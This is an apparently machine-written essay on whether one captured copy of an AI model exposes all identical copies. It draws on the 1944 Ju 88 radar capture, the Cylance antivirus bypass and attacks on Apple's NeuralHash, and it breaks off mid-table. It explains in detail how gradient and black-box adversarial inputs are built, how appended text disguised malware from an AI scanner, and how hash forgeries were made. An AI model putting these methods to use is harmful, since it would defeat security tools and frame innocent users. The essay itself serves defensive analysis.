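# Whether one captured copy of an AI exposes all the identical copies

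## The argument and what a captor gains

The captured-copy argument concerns any organisation that runs many copies of one AI model, such as an army with a fleet of drones, a car maker, or a machine adversary that has spread over many computers. The argument is that all the copies have the same weaknesses, so an opponent who captures and studies one may find an input that defeats it and use that input against the rest.

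The copies are alike because they have the same weights, the learned numbers that, together with the program that runs them, determine how a model responds to an input. Weights are ordinary data, and duplicating them takes almost no effort compared with learning them. A copy is one stored or running set of weights. Two copies with the same weights can still have different memories, instructions and surroundings. But if they receive exactly the same input, including memories and instructions, they compute the same result, apart from any randomness the program adds when it picks an output. Computer-security specialists call a population this uniform a monoculture, a term from biology, where a single pathogen can wipe out a genetically uniform crop.

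### Four conditions

One captured copy endangers the others only if four things hold:

1. The captor gets a usable copy.
2. The captor finds an input that makes this copy fail in a way that is useful to the captor.
3. The captor can deliver that input to the other copies.
4. The other copies still respond as the captured one did.

The argument depends on four conditions, so it is weaker than it sounds when stated in one sentence. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, all four hold about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The defender can also stop the captor by making any one of them fail. For instance, a drone might erase its memory before it hits the ground, or the fleet might receive new weights before the captor has finished work on the old ones.

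There appears to be no publicly documented case in which an army captured a copy of an enemy's AI model in wartime and used it to defeat the enemy's other copies. The evidence comes from analogy and experiment instead, so it is especially important to check which of these four conditions each case below met.

### What a captured machine holds

A captured drone or server contains program code as well as model weights, including any ordinary bugs in that code. It may also contain passwords and cryptographic keys, which let the captor impersonate the machine or read its traffic, and stored memories and orders, such as maps, logs or the next week's plan. The captor can use any of these to harm the rest of the fleet, and on the day of the capture a valid key may be more useful than the model.

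Armies had these problems long before AI, however, and the owner can fix them by revoking the key, changing the plan and patching the bug. Captured weights are different because they let the captor work out how every copy would respond to situations that none of them has yet faced, whereas a stolen order reveals only what one side intended on one day.

How much a captor can do depends on whether they can read the model's weights. A captor who can read them has white-box access and can compute how each change to an input changes the output. A manufacturer can try to prevent this by sealing the weights inside protected hardware. If the seal holds, the captor has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. This is still far more access than an opponent has who only meets the machine on the battlefield, because the captor can test it with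 as many inputs as they like.

### From the weights to an attack

An adversarial input is built to make a model fail in a way the attacker wants. The standard way to build one adapts a calculation used in training. During training, the program runs an example through the model, measures the error, and works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed. It then uses the result, called a gradient, to adjust the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* that an attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input instead.

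Take a model that computes a score and reports "target" whenever the score is positive. An attacker who wants a tank to go unnoticed proceeds like this:

1. Run the input x through the captured copy and note the score.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This is a list of numbers, one for each element of the input (each pixel, say), and each number is the rate at which the score rises as that element rises.
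3. Throw away the sizes and keep the signs.
4. Move every element by the same small amount e in the direction that lowers the score.

In symbols,

x' = x − e · sign(gradient of the score).

The best-known version, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. That is because it uses the gradient of the error, which an attacker wants to raise, rather than the gradient of the correct answer's score, which an attacker wants to lower.

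Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and reports a target when its score, 2a − b, is positive. At the point (1, 1) the score is 1, so the model reports a target. The gradient is (2, −1), with signs (+, −), so an attacker using a step of 0.4 lowers a to 0.6 and raises b to 1.4. The new score is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the model no longer reports a target. Every identical copy gives the same score at the same point, so the attacker does not have to repeat the search or even know where the other copies are.

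Now suppose the owner trained another copy separately, and its score came out as 2a + b − 2. This copy also gives 1 at the original input, (1, 1), so the two are indistinguishable there. At the attacker's point, (0.6, 1.4), it gives 1.2 + 1.4 − 2 = 0.6, so it still reports a target.

The differently trained copy is no stronger than the first. Its own gradient has the signs (+, +), and a step of the same size, 0.4, based on that gradient leads to (0.6, 0.6), where its score is also −0.2. It is protected only because its weak spot lies elsewhere, and the protection is incomplete. Lowering a lowers both models' scores, so the attack on the first model also reduced the second's score from 1 to 0.6. A step of just over a third is enough to flip the first model, and a step of just over 1 in the same direction would flip the second as well. Researchers use the term transfer for the success of an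 adversarial input, built on one model, against a different model. In this example, transfer requires a change three times as large, which is easier for the defender to notice.

Real inputs have thousands of elements, which favours the attacker. In a model that multiplies each element by a coefficient and adds the results, each step lowers the score by e times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. That sum is 3 in the example above. With 10,000 coefficients that average 0.1 in size, it is 1,000, so changing each element by little more than a thousandth pushes a score of 1 below zero. Large neural networks are not this simple, and a gradient is only reliable close to the input where it was computed, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

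Black-box access slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the captor can see the toy model's scores, three queries are enough to recover the whole gradient. The first is at (1, 1), the second is at (1.01, 1), where the score is 0.02 higher than at the first point, and the third is at (1, 1.01), where it is 0.01 lower. The same method takes 10,001 queries on an image with 10,000 elements. If the machine reveals only its decision, the captor can start from a heavily altered input that already fools it and shrink the alteration for as long as the input still fools the machine. The captor can also train an imitation on the machine's answers, attack the imitation with white-box methods, and rely on the attack transferring to the machine.

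An attacker needs his own copy because finding an attack can take many queries. Zhang and colleagues describe a buyer of a self-driving car who wants to cause an accident in someone else's. He may need about 10,000 queries to find an attack, which he can run unobserved on his own car but not on the victim's. He then alters a road sign in the way that fooled his car and waits for the victim to drive past. The paper calls this a replication attack and claims that what works on one copy can always be replicated on every other identical copy.

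Identical copies respond identically because the same weights and the same input give the same output, so no experiment is needed to show this. But the victim may not receive the same input. A second car sees the sign from another distance, in different light, through a slightly dirtier lens. The physical cases are hard mostly for this reason. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attack still works on copies that have been deliberately altered.

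### Why failing together matters

The danger of a fleet of identical copies is that many can fail at once. The average failure rate doesn't show this danger, and it may well be no higher than for a fleet of varied machines.

If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1 probability of failing on some occasion, the expected loss is 100 copies, however alike they are. If the failures are independent, the actual loss stays close to 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If the copies are identical and all meet the same input, the owner loses none nine times in ten and all 1,000 one time in ten. An army that needs 800 working drones for an operation would therefore fall short one time in ten with the identical fleet. With the independent fleet, it would fall short only if more than 200 drones failed at once, which is over ten standard deviations above the average.

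Most fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, and the middle is less comfortable than one might guess. For N copies with failure probability p, and a correlation r between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the total loss is

N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · r).

With r = 0 this gives the standard deviation of 9.5, and with r = 1 it gives 300. With r = 0.1, a correlation that would look negligible between any two machines, it gives about 95, ten times the figure for independent copies. A little shared weakness therefore has a large effect in a large fleet, and a defender who makes the copies only somewhat different should expect to keep much of the problem.

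The calculation understates the danger from an enemy because it treats failure as luck. A captor who has found a working input can hold it back until the fleet matters most. A 2004 post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker gave two reasons why common software suffers more from viruses than rare software does: attackers prefer common targets, and an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches are susceptible. The first reason applies directly to a captured copy, because a year of work on it is far more worthwhile if the result defeats a thousand drones instead of one.

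### From Windows to weapons

The best-known version of the argument appeared in September 2003, when seven security specialists criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The paper cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its main examples were Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer). It argued that these worms spread fast because nearly all the machines had the same vulnerabilities, so little guesswork was needed for each new one.

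Their most durable point concerns spare capacity. Engineers protect a service against random faults by duplicating it, as a hospital does with a backup generator. This works when faults strike separately, but not when an attack can reach every duplicate and exploit the same flaw in each. Against such attacks, they recommended using more than one kind of system, much as farmers plant different crops and investors hold different assets. In the calculation above, extra machines raise N and diversity lowers r.

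Windows met the four conditions with unusual ease, because an attacker could buy a copy in any computer shop instead of capturing one, and could deliver an attack to the others over the internet. A weapon on a battlefield is harder to obtain and to reach. The report was also part of a commercial dispute. The trade association that published it had campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s, although it stated that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

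Critics mostly accepted the reasoning but doubted the remedy. Scott Bradner (2004), a writer on computer networks, agreed that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw. But he said nobody could assemble ten, or even many more than three, and he called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant". Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later came to a similar view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, he argued that one system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by less expert staff, and that two varieties are hardly better than one when biological diversity runs to hundreds or millions. Both objections concern the difficulty of getting enough different systems, so they apply to AI models to the extent that making a different model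 is as slow and expensive as making a different operating system.

A more searching reply came out of a practical decision. The US Air Force had begun to require nearly identical software on all its new desktop machines, and in October 2007 it had a group of experts meet to consider whether this was wise. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, which Fred Schneider wrote with his Cornell colleague Ken Birman, sorts attacks into three classes and finds that uniformity affects each of them differently:

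| Class of attack | What it exploits | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the machine | Helps the defender: experts can get one standard set-up right |
| Technology | Design or programming errors in the product | Helps the attacker: every machine has the same error |
| Trust | The assumption that other machines in the group are honest | Helps the defender: a varied group offers the attacker more ways in |

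The entry for trust attacks is surprising because diversity makes these attacks easier. If the machines in a group trust each other, an attacker needs to break into only one of them, and in a varied group he can pick the weakest. If AI copies act on each other's messages, an attacker who breaks into one can exploit that trust as well as any shared flaw in the weights.

For technology attacks, the workshop recommended artificial diversity, which means automatically making random changes to a program that leave its function intact. Windows Vista already did this by shuffling where the operating system keeps things in memory. An attack that relies on finding something at a known address then tends to crash the program instead of seizing control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible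 defence, and that the conventional fear of monocultures oversimplifies. The workshop report acknowledges that the protection is only probabilistic, and that in combat a crashed machine may not be much better than a hijacked one. The participants had no data on how common each class of attack was, but they believed that configuration attacks dominated and suggested that the National Security Agency could check.

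An adversarial input is closest to a technology attack, since it exploits a flaw that the builder left in the product. But the easy remedy for technology attacks does not help here, because shuffling where a computer stores a model's weights leaves the weights unchanged, and the model gives the same answer to the same picture. Per-copy diversity, meaning deliberate differences between copies that stop an attack on one from working on the others, has to change what the model computes. Such changes are harder to make without making some copies worse at their job.

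In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre applies the argument to weapons that would select and attack targets without a human decision. He reasons that if one such weapon has a software flaw, all identical weapons probably have it, so a military must add up the damage that all of them could do before anyone intervened. He lists "behavioral hacking" among the causes of failure. In behavioral hacking, an enemy exploits a system's predictable behaviour to trick it, which is close to what a captor with an adversarial input would do.

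He gives reasons to expect that there will be flaws for a captor to find. Even rigorously tested software has between 0.1 and 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Neural networks also fail in stranger ways. In one experiment he cites, image classifiers identified what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. His most striking example involved no enemy. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. A captor would hope to find an input that had the same effect on every copy. The F-22 example concerns conventional software, but it shows that identical systems can all fail together with little warning.

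The harm from a shared flaw depends on how soon a human can step in. Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting program. A crew fires the HARM missile at a particular radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes, so the crew can stop firing after one wrong hit. The Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area and dives into any radar it finds, stays up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone that needed no approval for its strikes could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The longer the fleet keeps responding as the captured copy did, the more times an enemy can exploit the flaw.

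More recently, in *AI in Government*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, prue (2025) extended the worry to models from different companies, arguing that they have similar architectures and overlapping training data. Prue illustrates the risk with an invented crisis but gives no measurements of joint failure. The case is much stronger for copies with identical weights.

### Captured soldiers and captured copies

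Armies have always lost prisoners without fearing that the enemy would learn from them how to defeat every remaining soldier. Scharre attributes this to human idiosyncrasy. One person's mistake can kill many, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. People can also disregard an order that makes no sense, and most soldiers would take a radio message to attack friendly forces for an enemy ruse. Scharre cites no data for this contrast between people and identical AIs. It seems right as a matter of degree, but it is easy to overstate, since soldiers share training and doctrine, and a trick that fools one sentry may fool the next.

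The other difference is that a captor can reset an AI copy, which is impossible with a human prisoner. The captor can save the copy's state, try an input, then restore the saved state and try again, and the copy will have no memory of the earlier attempt. A human prisoner remembers the lies an interrogator has already tried. The captor can also duplicate the copy and run attempts in parallel on many computers. An attack may require 10,000 probes, which is routine with a captured model but impractical with a person.

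Some writers remove this difference by imagining people who can be copied. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, describes a future economy dominated by "ems", which are emulations of human brains that run on computers. His ems dread mind theft, because a thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy or extract its secrets. They fear for the stolen mind and what it knows, so the threat resembles the loss of keys and stored orders more than the loss of weights. Bryan Caplan's reply on the site Econlib (2016) is closer to the present argument. He observed that ordinary humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. Whoever has that control can test approaches on a few dozen copies, discard those copies, and apply the successful approach to the rest. Ems would grow apart as they had different experiences, but copies of a model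 with fixed weights differ only in what they store and what they see. A captor's best input would be one that works regardless of both.

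## A German night fighter captured in 1944

The closest wartime precedent for the captured-copy argument involves a radar. In July 1944 the Royal Air Force (RAF) acquired one intact German night fighter and used what it learned from that aircraft against others with the same equipment.

The aircraft, a Junkers Ju 88 G-1, landed at RAF Woodbridge in Suffolk at 4.25 a.m. on 13 July. Its pilot had apparently flown in the opposite direction to the one he intended, and he believed he was near Berlin. He had almost no fuel left, so he landed at once. The RAF captured the three crew members unhurt and soon flew the aircraft in trials.

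### What the examiners found

RAF examiners finished their report on 16 July, three days after the landing. The report, which appears in Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge*, describes two devices that mattered to the bombers. The German crew used the SN-2 radar to find bombers in the dark. Flensburg, a receiver that transmitted nothing itself, picked up the signals of British radars such as Monica. Monica, a small radar in a bomber's tail, warned the bomber's crew when an aircraft approached from behind, but its signals also revealed the bomber's position to a fighter carrying Flensburg. Some later accounts say the Ju 88 also had a Naxos receiver, which homed on the bombers' ground-mapping radar, but the examiners did not list one.

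The most useful fact about the SN-2 was its frequency, about 90 megahertz (MHz). The RAF could already confuse German radar with Window, bundles of metallised strips that bombers threw out as they flew. Jack Furner, a wartime navigator, describes its first use, over Hamburg in July 1943, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), the record of a seminar on electronic warfare. The strips were 30 centimetres long, and 2,000 of them looked like a heavy bomber on the German ground radars that directed guns and searchlights.

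Those strips did not jam the SN-2 because they were the wrong length. A thin strip reflects best when it is about half as long as the radio wave that hits it. The wavelength in metres is 300 divided by the frequency in MHz, so the best length is

L = 150 / frequency in MHz.

The ground radars worked at around 500 MHz, for which the formula gives a strip length of 0.3 metres, the length used at Hamburg. For the SN-2 it gives 150/90, or about 1.67 metres, more than five times as long. Once the examiners had measured the frequency of one set, they knew roughly how long a strip had to be to confuse every other set on the same frequency.

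### From ten days to six months

The British turned this knowledge into some countermeasures much faster than others. Heroes Of Our Time's 2009 magazine article *One of Our Junkers Has Landed* gives the fullest account of the dates but few references, so the intervals are approximate.

| Date | Days after the landing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 1944 | 0 | The Ju 88 lands at Woodbridge |
| 16 July | 3 | RAF examiners complete their report |
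| 23 July | 10 | The British have a new kind of Window that works against the SN-2 |
| End of August | about 49 | Bomber Command orders crews to switch off or remove Monica |

The new strips were ready on 23 July. Bombers may have dropped them over Germany that night or somewhat later, so at least ten days passed before their first use.

Ending the use of Monica took much longer, even though crews only had to switch it off. Derek Jackson, a physicist and RAF officer, tested the captured Flensburg against a Monica set and found that it gave a clear bearing from 45 miles away, and possibly from as far as 130. Bomber Command did not believe him, even after he repeated the test with a few Lancaster bombers and got the same result. He finally had more than 70 Lancasters fly a circuit between Gloucester and Cambridge while he flew as navigator in the Ju 88, and he could pick out individual aircraft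 with Flensburg. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, gave the order to stop using Monica only after that test.

Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar that the RAF withdrew Monica "promptly" once it worked out what Flensburg was for. The two accounts are compatible if the delay came before Bomber Command accepted the finding. Either way, the engineers had strong evidence weeks before their commanders acted on it.

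A third countermeasure took longer. British night fighters carried a receiver called Serrate, which homed on the signals of the radar that German fighters had used before the SN-2. In the summer of 1943, one squadron made 1,180 Serrate contacts in 233 sorties, about five per sortie. After the Germans changed to the SN-2, the same squadron made only seven in all of July 1944. The British began developing a Serrate for the new frequency, but one of the squadrons that received it did not use it until January 1945, about six months after the landing. A captor may therefore be able to use some of what they learn within days, while other parts take months of engineering.

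### The German reply

The Germans answered by building SN-2 sets that worked on several frequencies around the original one. If a set moved to 75 MHz, for example, strips 2 metres long would return the strongest echo, and strips cut for 90 MHz would return a weaker one. British bombers would have to carry more than one length of strip and drop fewer of each. The change would also weaken jammers, which are transmitters that drown a radar in noise, because a jammer covering four frequencies could put only a quarter of its power on each.

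This was an early form of per-copy diversity, but the Germans could not keep the differences between sets secret for long. A radar transmits on its own frequency whenever its crew uses it, so an enemy with a suitable receiver can discover the new frequency without capturing another aircraft.

The altered sets do not seem to have made the SN-2 as effective as it had been before July 1944, though it is hard to say how well they worked. The British fitted aircraft with Piperack, a transmitter for jamming night-fighter radar. In January 1945 the German fighter commander Adolf Galland said that British jamming was blotting out both ground and airborne search equipment. When the RAF bombed an oil refinery at Böhlen in March 1945, German airborne radar operators met severe jamming and had great difficulty finding the bombers among the Window echoes.

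The Berlin radar was a more thorough answer. It used a wavelength of about 9 centimetres, so the strips made for the SN-2 were far too long to work against it. It entered service in April 1945, nine months after the Woodbridge landing and a month before the war in Europe ended, and only about 25 sets were used.

### Did bomber losses fall?

British losses fell in the months after the landing, but the figures do not establish how much of the fall was due to the captured aircraft. Furner says Bomber Command lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 sorties during its campaign against Berlin between November 1943 and March 1944, a rate of 6 per cent. According to *The Bomber War*, the Government of Canada's official history, 16 crews were lost in 1,402 sorties during raids on Bonn, Stuttgart and Nuremberg in October 1944, a rate of 1.14 per cent.

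This is a poor before-and-after comparison. The Berlin campaign ended more than three months before the landing, and Berlin lies much deeper in Germany than Bonn. Allied armies were also advancing across France and Belgium. Harris wrote in his official despatch that this advance and the full development of jamming coincided in September 1944 and together broke the German defences. Martin Streetly, who has written several books on the RAF's jamming units, attributes the night fighters' final decline to the loss of experienced crews and a shortage of fuel after the Allies bombed the oil industry. British Mosquito fighters were also waiting near German airfields.

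A raid on Bochum on the night of 4 November 1944 shows that jamming one sensor helped the British much less when the defenders had good warning from another source. The British still had their new Window and had removed Monica more than two months earlier, yet they lost 28 of 749 aircraft, or 3.7 per cent, more than three times the rate on the October raids. German listening stations had detected the bombers while they were still assembling over England. Cloud over France had also forced the bombers onto a route with a long flight over German territory. The German fighters took off in good time and got in among the bombers.

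The most direct evidence that the SN-2 became less useful comes from German crews. Gerhard Heilig, a former RAF radio operator who later translated many of their combat reports, told the seminar that from late summer 1944 the crews often left their radar off because they expected to see nothing on it. The timing fits the arrival of the new strips. But this is Heilig's impression of the reports, without a count, and it doesn't show how many bombers survived as a result.

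Price estimates that jamming and all other electronic protection saved about a thousand heavy bombers and their crews, or roughly 7,000 men, over the entire war, though he stresses that nobody can say for certain which bombers would otherwise have been lost. The Woodbridge aircraft can account for only part of that total, so Aircrew Remembered's claim that the changes that followed the capture saved many thousands of Allied aircrew seems too confident.

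### The four conditions

The first condition, a usable copy, held unusually well because the RAF had a working aircraft to fly and a crew to question. The second condition also held, since strips of the right length hid bombers from the SN-2, and turning off Monica removed the signal that Flensburg homed on.

The strips were easy to deliver because the bombers dropped them and a night fighter had to approach the bombers to do its job, so the British did not need to know where any particular fighter was. Not every fleet is so easy to reach. An attacker who wants to show an altered road sign to a particular car, for example, has a harder task.

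The fourth condition, that the others still respond as the captured one did, held at first, but later only in part. Sets on the original frequency remained vulnerable, while the altered ones needed different strips or more jamming. The crews also changed their behaviour. They could fly where ground controllers sent them and look for bombers by eye, so a fighter with a useless radar was still dangerous. The case is therefore good evidence that one captured unit can expose a component that the whole fleet shares, but weaker evidence that exposing that component defeats the fleet.

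### How long a fleet stays exposed

The dates suggest a simple measure of the harm a capture can do. The period of exposure runs from the captor's first use of what they learned until the owner has changed the fleet. If the captor needs a days after the capture to start using the knowledge, and the owner needs b days after the capture to change every machine, then

period of exposure = b − a,

or zero if the owner finishes first.

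Most fleets change gradually, so the number of machines still exposed each day also matters. Suppose an owner has 1,000 machines, and the captor begins to exploit their weakness on day 10. The owner starts refitting on day 40 and finishes on day 100, working at a steady rate. All 1,000 machines are exposed for 30 days, then an average of 500 for 60 days, for a total of 60,000 machine-days. If the owner had started on day 10 and refitted at the same rate, the total would have been 30,000. The 30-day delay does as much harm as the 60 days of refitting because the entire fleet is exposed throughout it.

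An owner may not know that a copy has been captured. The Luftwaffe lost aircraft constantly, and one more missing crew probably gave it little reason to suspect that the British had an intact SN-2. The RAF classified its report as top secret because of the radar. But using the knowledge gives some of it away, because a German who found one of the new strips on the ground could measure it and work out which frequency it was meant for. A captor must therefore choose between attacking early, which warns the owner, and waiting, during which a routine change to the fleet could make the knowledge useless.

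Monica shows that an owner's delay in ending an exposure need not have a technical cause. According to Heroes Of Our Time, German fighters had been homing on Monica since the end of 1943, so the British bombers were exposed for about eight months. For the last seven weeks of those eight months, the British held a working Flensburg, and crews could have ended the exposure by switching Monica off.

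### Where software differs

To switch to a new radar frequency, factories had to build or alter equipment and mechanics had to fit it to each aircraft. The owner of an AI fleet can send new weights by radio, if suitable ones exist, and change every machine that receives them. This could reduce b from months to hours.

How quickly a fleet can receive new weights depends on its links. A link that carries 1 million bits per second takes a little over two hours to deliver a 1-gigabyte file (8 billion bits). If one transmitter broadcasts to the whole fleet, the time is the same for a thousand machines as for one. But if enemy jamming cuts the rate to a hundredth, delivery takes more than nine days, nearly as long as the British needed to produce their new strips. Machines that keep radio silence or have flown out of range keep using the old weights until they return.

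The captor may be faster too. The British had to make strips and load them onto bombers, but an attacker may need only a printed pattern to deliver an adversarial input. Software therefore shortens both a and b, and the fleet is safer only if the owner saves more time than the captor does.

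## An antivirus product and a phone's image matcher, each attacked from one copy

When a company ships a product with an AI model inside, an attacker can buy a copy. In 2019 and 2021, outsiders studied single copies of an antivirus program and a phone's image matcher, and found inputs that should have fooled every other copy. The antivirus company has since changed its model, and the phone maker has dropped its plan for the matcher. These cases are closer to the captured-copy argument than the German radar is, because the copies shared a set of weights.

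### The antivirus product

CylancePROTECT used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. Older antivirus programs mostly look for signatures, which are pieces of code or data unique to one piece of malware, so their makers must keep sending out new ones. Cylance, its maker, trained a model on about a billion files to recognise malware nobody had seen before. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company retrained the model only about every six months, and customers could put off updating. An attacker who found a weakness could therefore expect it to last for some time.

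Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who worked for a security company in Sydney, bought a copy and took it apart. They wrote in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that they were not AI experts. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the attack and the write-up took about a week. They had also tried to get a product from a rival, CrowdStrike, but it was harder to obtain. A company that is careful about who gets its software can therefore make the first of the four conditions harder to meet.

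The program measured many properties of a file and turned them into a list of 7,000 numbers. Three tables of weights then converted the list into 256 numbers, then another 256, then a single score. The tables held about 1.86 million weights (7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256). The score ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. The company had encrypted the model, but the program had to decrypt it to use it, so the key was on every customer's computer. The researchers could also have the program score any file they chose, as often as they liked.

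### Why a game's text disguised malware

Most of a file's properties are hard to change without breaking the program inside it. But some of the 7,000 numbers depended on whether the file contained certain text, which can be added without changing what the program does. The researchers only had to find out which text the model associated with harmless files.

The researchers found a clue in a short list of exceptions, which the company had apparently added because the model kept raising false alarms about certain legitimate programs, including a popular online game. They guessed that the company had also retrained the model to accept the game, and that the game's text might now count heavily in any file's favour. When they added that text to Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999.

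A simple sum shows why the same text could disguise unrelated malware. Suppose a file has 20 suspicious features, and each lowers its score by 40, for a total of −800. If 400 pieces of harmless-looking text each add 4, the score rises to +800, even with all 20 suspicious features still there. The text adds 1,600 whatever else the file contains, so the attacker can reuse it on other malware. Cylance's network was more complicated than a sum, which may be why the text did not work on every file.

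The researchers tried it on 384 malicious files. Vice reported that the average score rose from −920 to 630 on the scale above, and that about 84 per cent of the files passed as harmless. When Skylight Cyber added the text more than once, the average rose to 750 and 88.54 per cent of the files, or 340, passed. The researchers also ran some of the altered malware on machines protected by the product, which did not stop it.

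### Was it universal?

BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, replied that the method was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one component of the product in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the method worked only 50 per cent of the time in Cylance's own tests.

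These percentages measure how many malicious files the text could disguise, not how many copies of the product a disguised file could fool, so they matter less to the captured-copy argument than they seem to. Identical copies classify a file the same way, so an attacker could test his files on his own copy and send out only those that passed. Even if half of them failed, he would lose only a few minutes' work.

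The company's point about components is stronger. The product also used signatures and hand-written rules, and customers could turn on defences that monitored a computer's memory and controlled its scripts. But Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the AI took precedence in detection. The researchers' trials on protected machines also suggest that the other components did little against these files, at least with the settings the researchers used.

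### The fix and how long it took

Ashkenazy and Zini published on 18 July 2019 without warning the company, although they withheld the name of the game. By 21 July, the company had corrected the model that scored files on its own servers, and it began sending the correction to customers' machines over the following days. The company made the program check for signs of tampering with a file's features, enabled the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

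This was far faster than the nine months between the landing at Woodbridge and the first use of Germany's Berlin radar. But on 7 September, 51 days after the first announcement, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition, and published the name of the game and the text. Some of the company's customers were therefore exposed for a few days, and others for more than seven weeks.

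It is less clear how much the fix achieved beyond blocking this particular text. The company asked SE Labs, an independent tester, to alter common malware with the researchers' technique and some others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product detected every altered file, which is good evidence that the original method no longer worked. But an attacker who bought a copy of the updated product could study the new model and look for a different weakness, and that is harder to rule out by testing known techniques.

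The CERT Coordination Center expected such weaknesses to persist because the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", though it based this judgement on experience with similar networks in other fields, such as face recognition. Ashkenazy added that the model favoured games for a reason, so removing the bias might cause more false alarms.

The researchers tested every condition except the third, delivery, because they attacked nobody else's computer. Delivery would not have been much of an obstacle, since people who spread malware already know how to get files onto strangers' machines. The fast update and the differences between products were the main limits on the damage. Ashkenazy suspected that someone could study other AI-based antivirus programs in the same way, but would probably need a different attack.

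Language models have begun to do some of the work of studying an installed copy. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language model repeatedly analyses another security product, Cortex, to learn what it detects and how.

### The image matcher

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies checked images on their own servers, but Apple wanted each phone to do part of the work, so that the company would learn nothing about most people's photos. The phone would use a model called NeuralHash to turn each photo into a short code, or hash, and compare that hash with an encrypted database of hashes of known abuse images.

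An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. NeuralHash was meant to give the same hash when someone resized or compressed an image, and a different one when the image showed something else. A neural network with 1.8 million weights first converted the image into 128 numbers. The program then computed 96 weighted sums of those numbers and recorded a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for the rest. Two images matched if all 96 digits were the same.

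The phone could not determine whether a photo matched. Apple's servers could do so only after an account reached a threshold number of matches, initially 30. They could then decrypt a small version of each matching image, and an employee would look at these before Apple reported anyone. Apple (2021) reports 3 false matches in a test on 100 million photographs. To be safe, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

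At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos should expect 0.1 false matches, so getting 30 by accident is practically impossible. But the calculation covers only accidental matches, and someone who can make false matches deliberately needs to get only 30 of them into the victim's account.

Apple also made the copies identical on purpose. It promised to send the same operating system to every user worldwide, so that no government could make it search particular people's phones for something else and outside researchers could check the software for everyone by inspecting one copy. Giving each phone a different matcher would have undermined that promise, because an inspector who checked one phone would learn much less about the others.

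### From one phone to a matching pair

AppleInsider reported that a Reddit user had found the matcher already present in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system, and rebuilt it as a working program that anyone could test. Within hours of the user publishing the details, someone else produced two different images with the same hash, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. OSNews identifies that person as Cory Cornelius.

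Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). They took the weights from a Mac and rebuilt the network in their own software. To check the rebuilt network, they compared its hashes with those from a separately extracted copy on 100,000 images. The hashes differed in one digit out of 9.6 million.

They used gradients to attack the matcher in two ways. For evasion, they altered an image until its hash changed, so that it would no longer match the database. For forgery, they altered an innocent image until its hash matched one in the database. Evasion was far easier because it required changing only one of the hash's 96 digits, while forgery required matching all of them. Evasion took about 5 steps of computation on average, and a successful forgery took about 1,190.

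By comparison, Bhatia and Meng (2022) used only black-box access in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*. They found that blending two images changed the hash gradually from one image's hash towards the other's, and they used this regularity to guide their attacks.

| Aim | Access to the matcher | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Weights | Succeeded on all 10,000 images | Struppek and colleagues |
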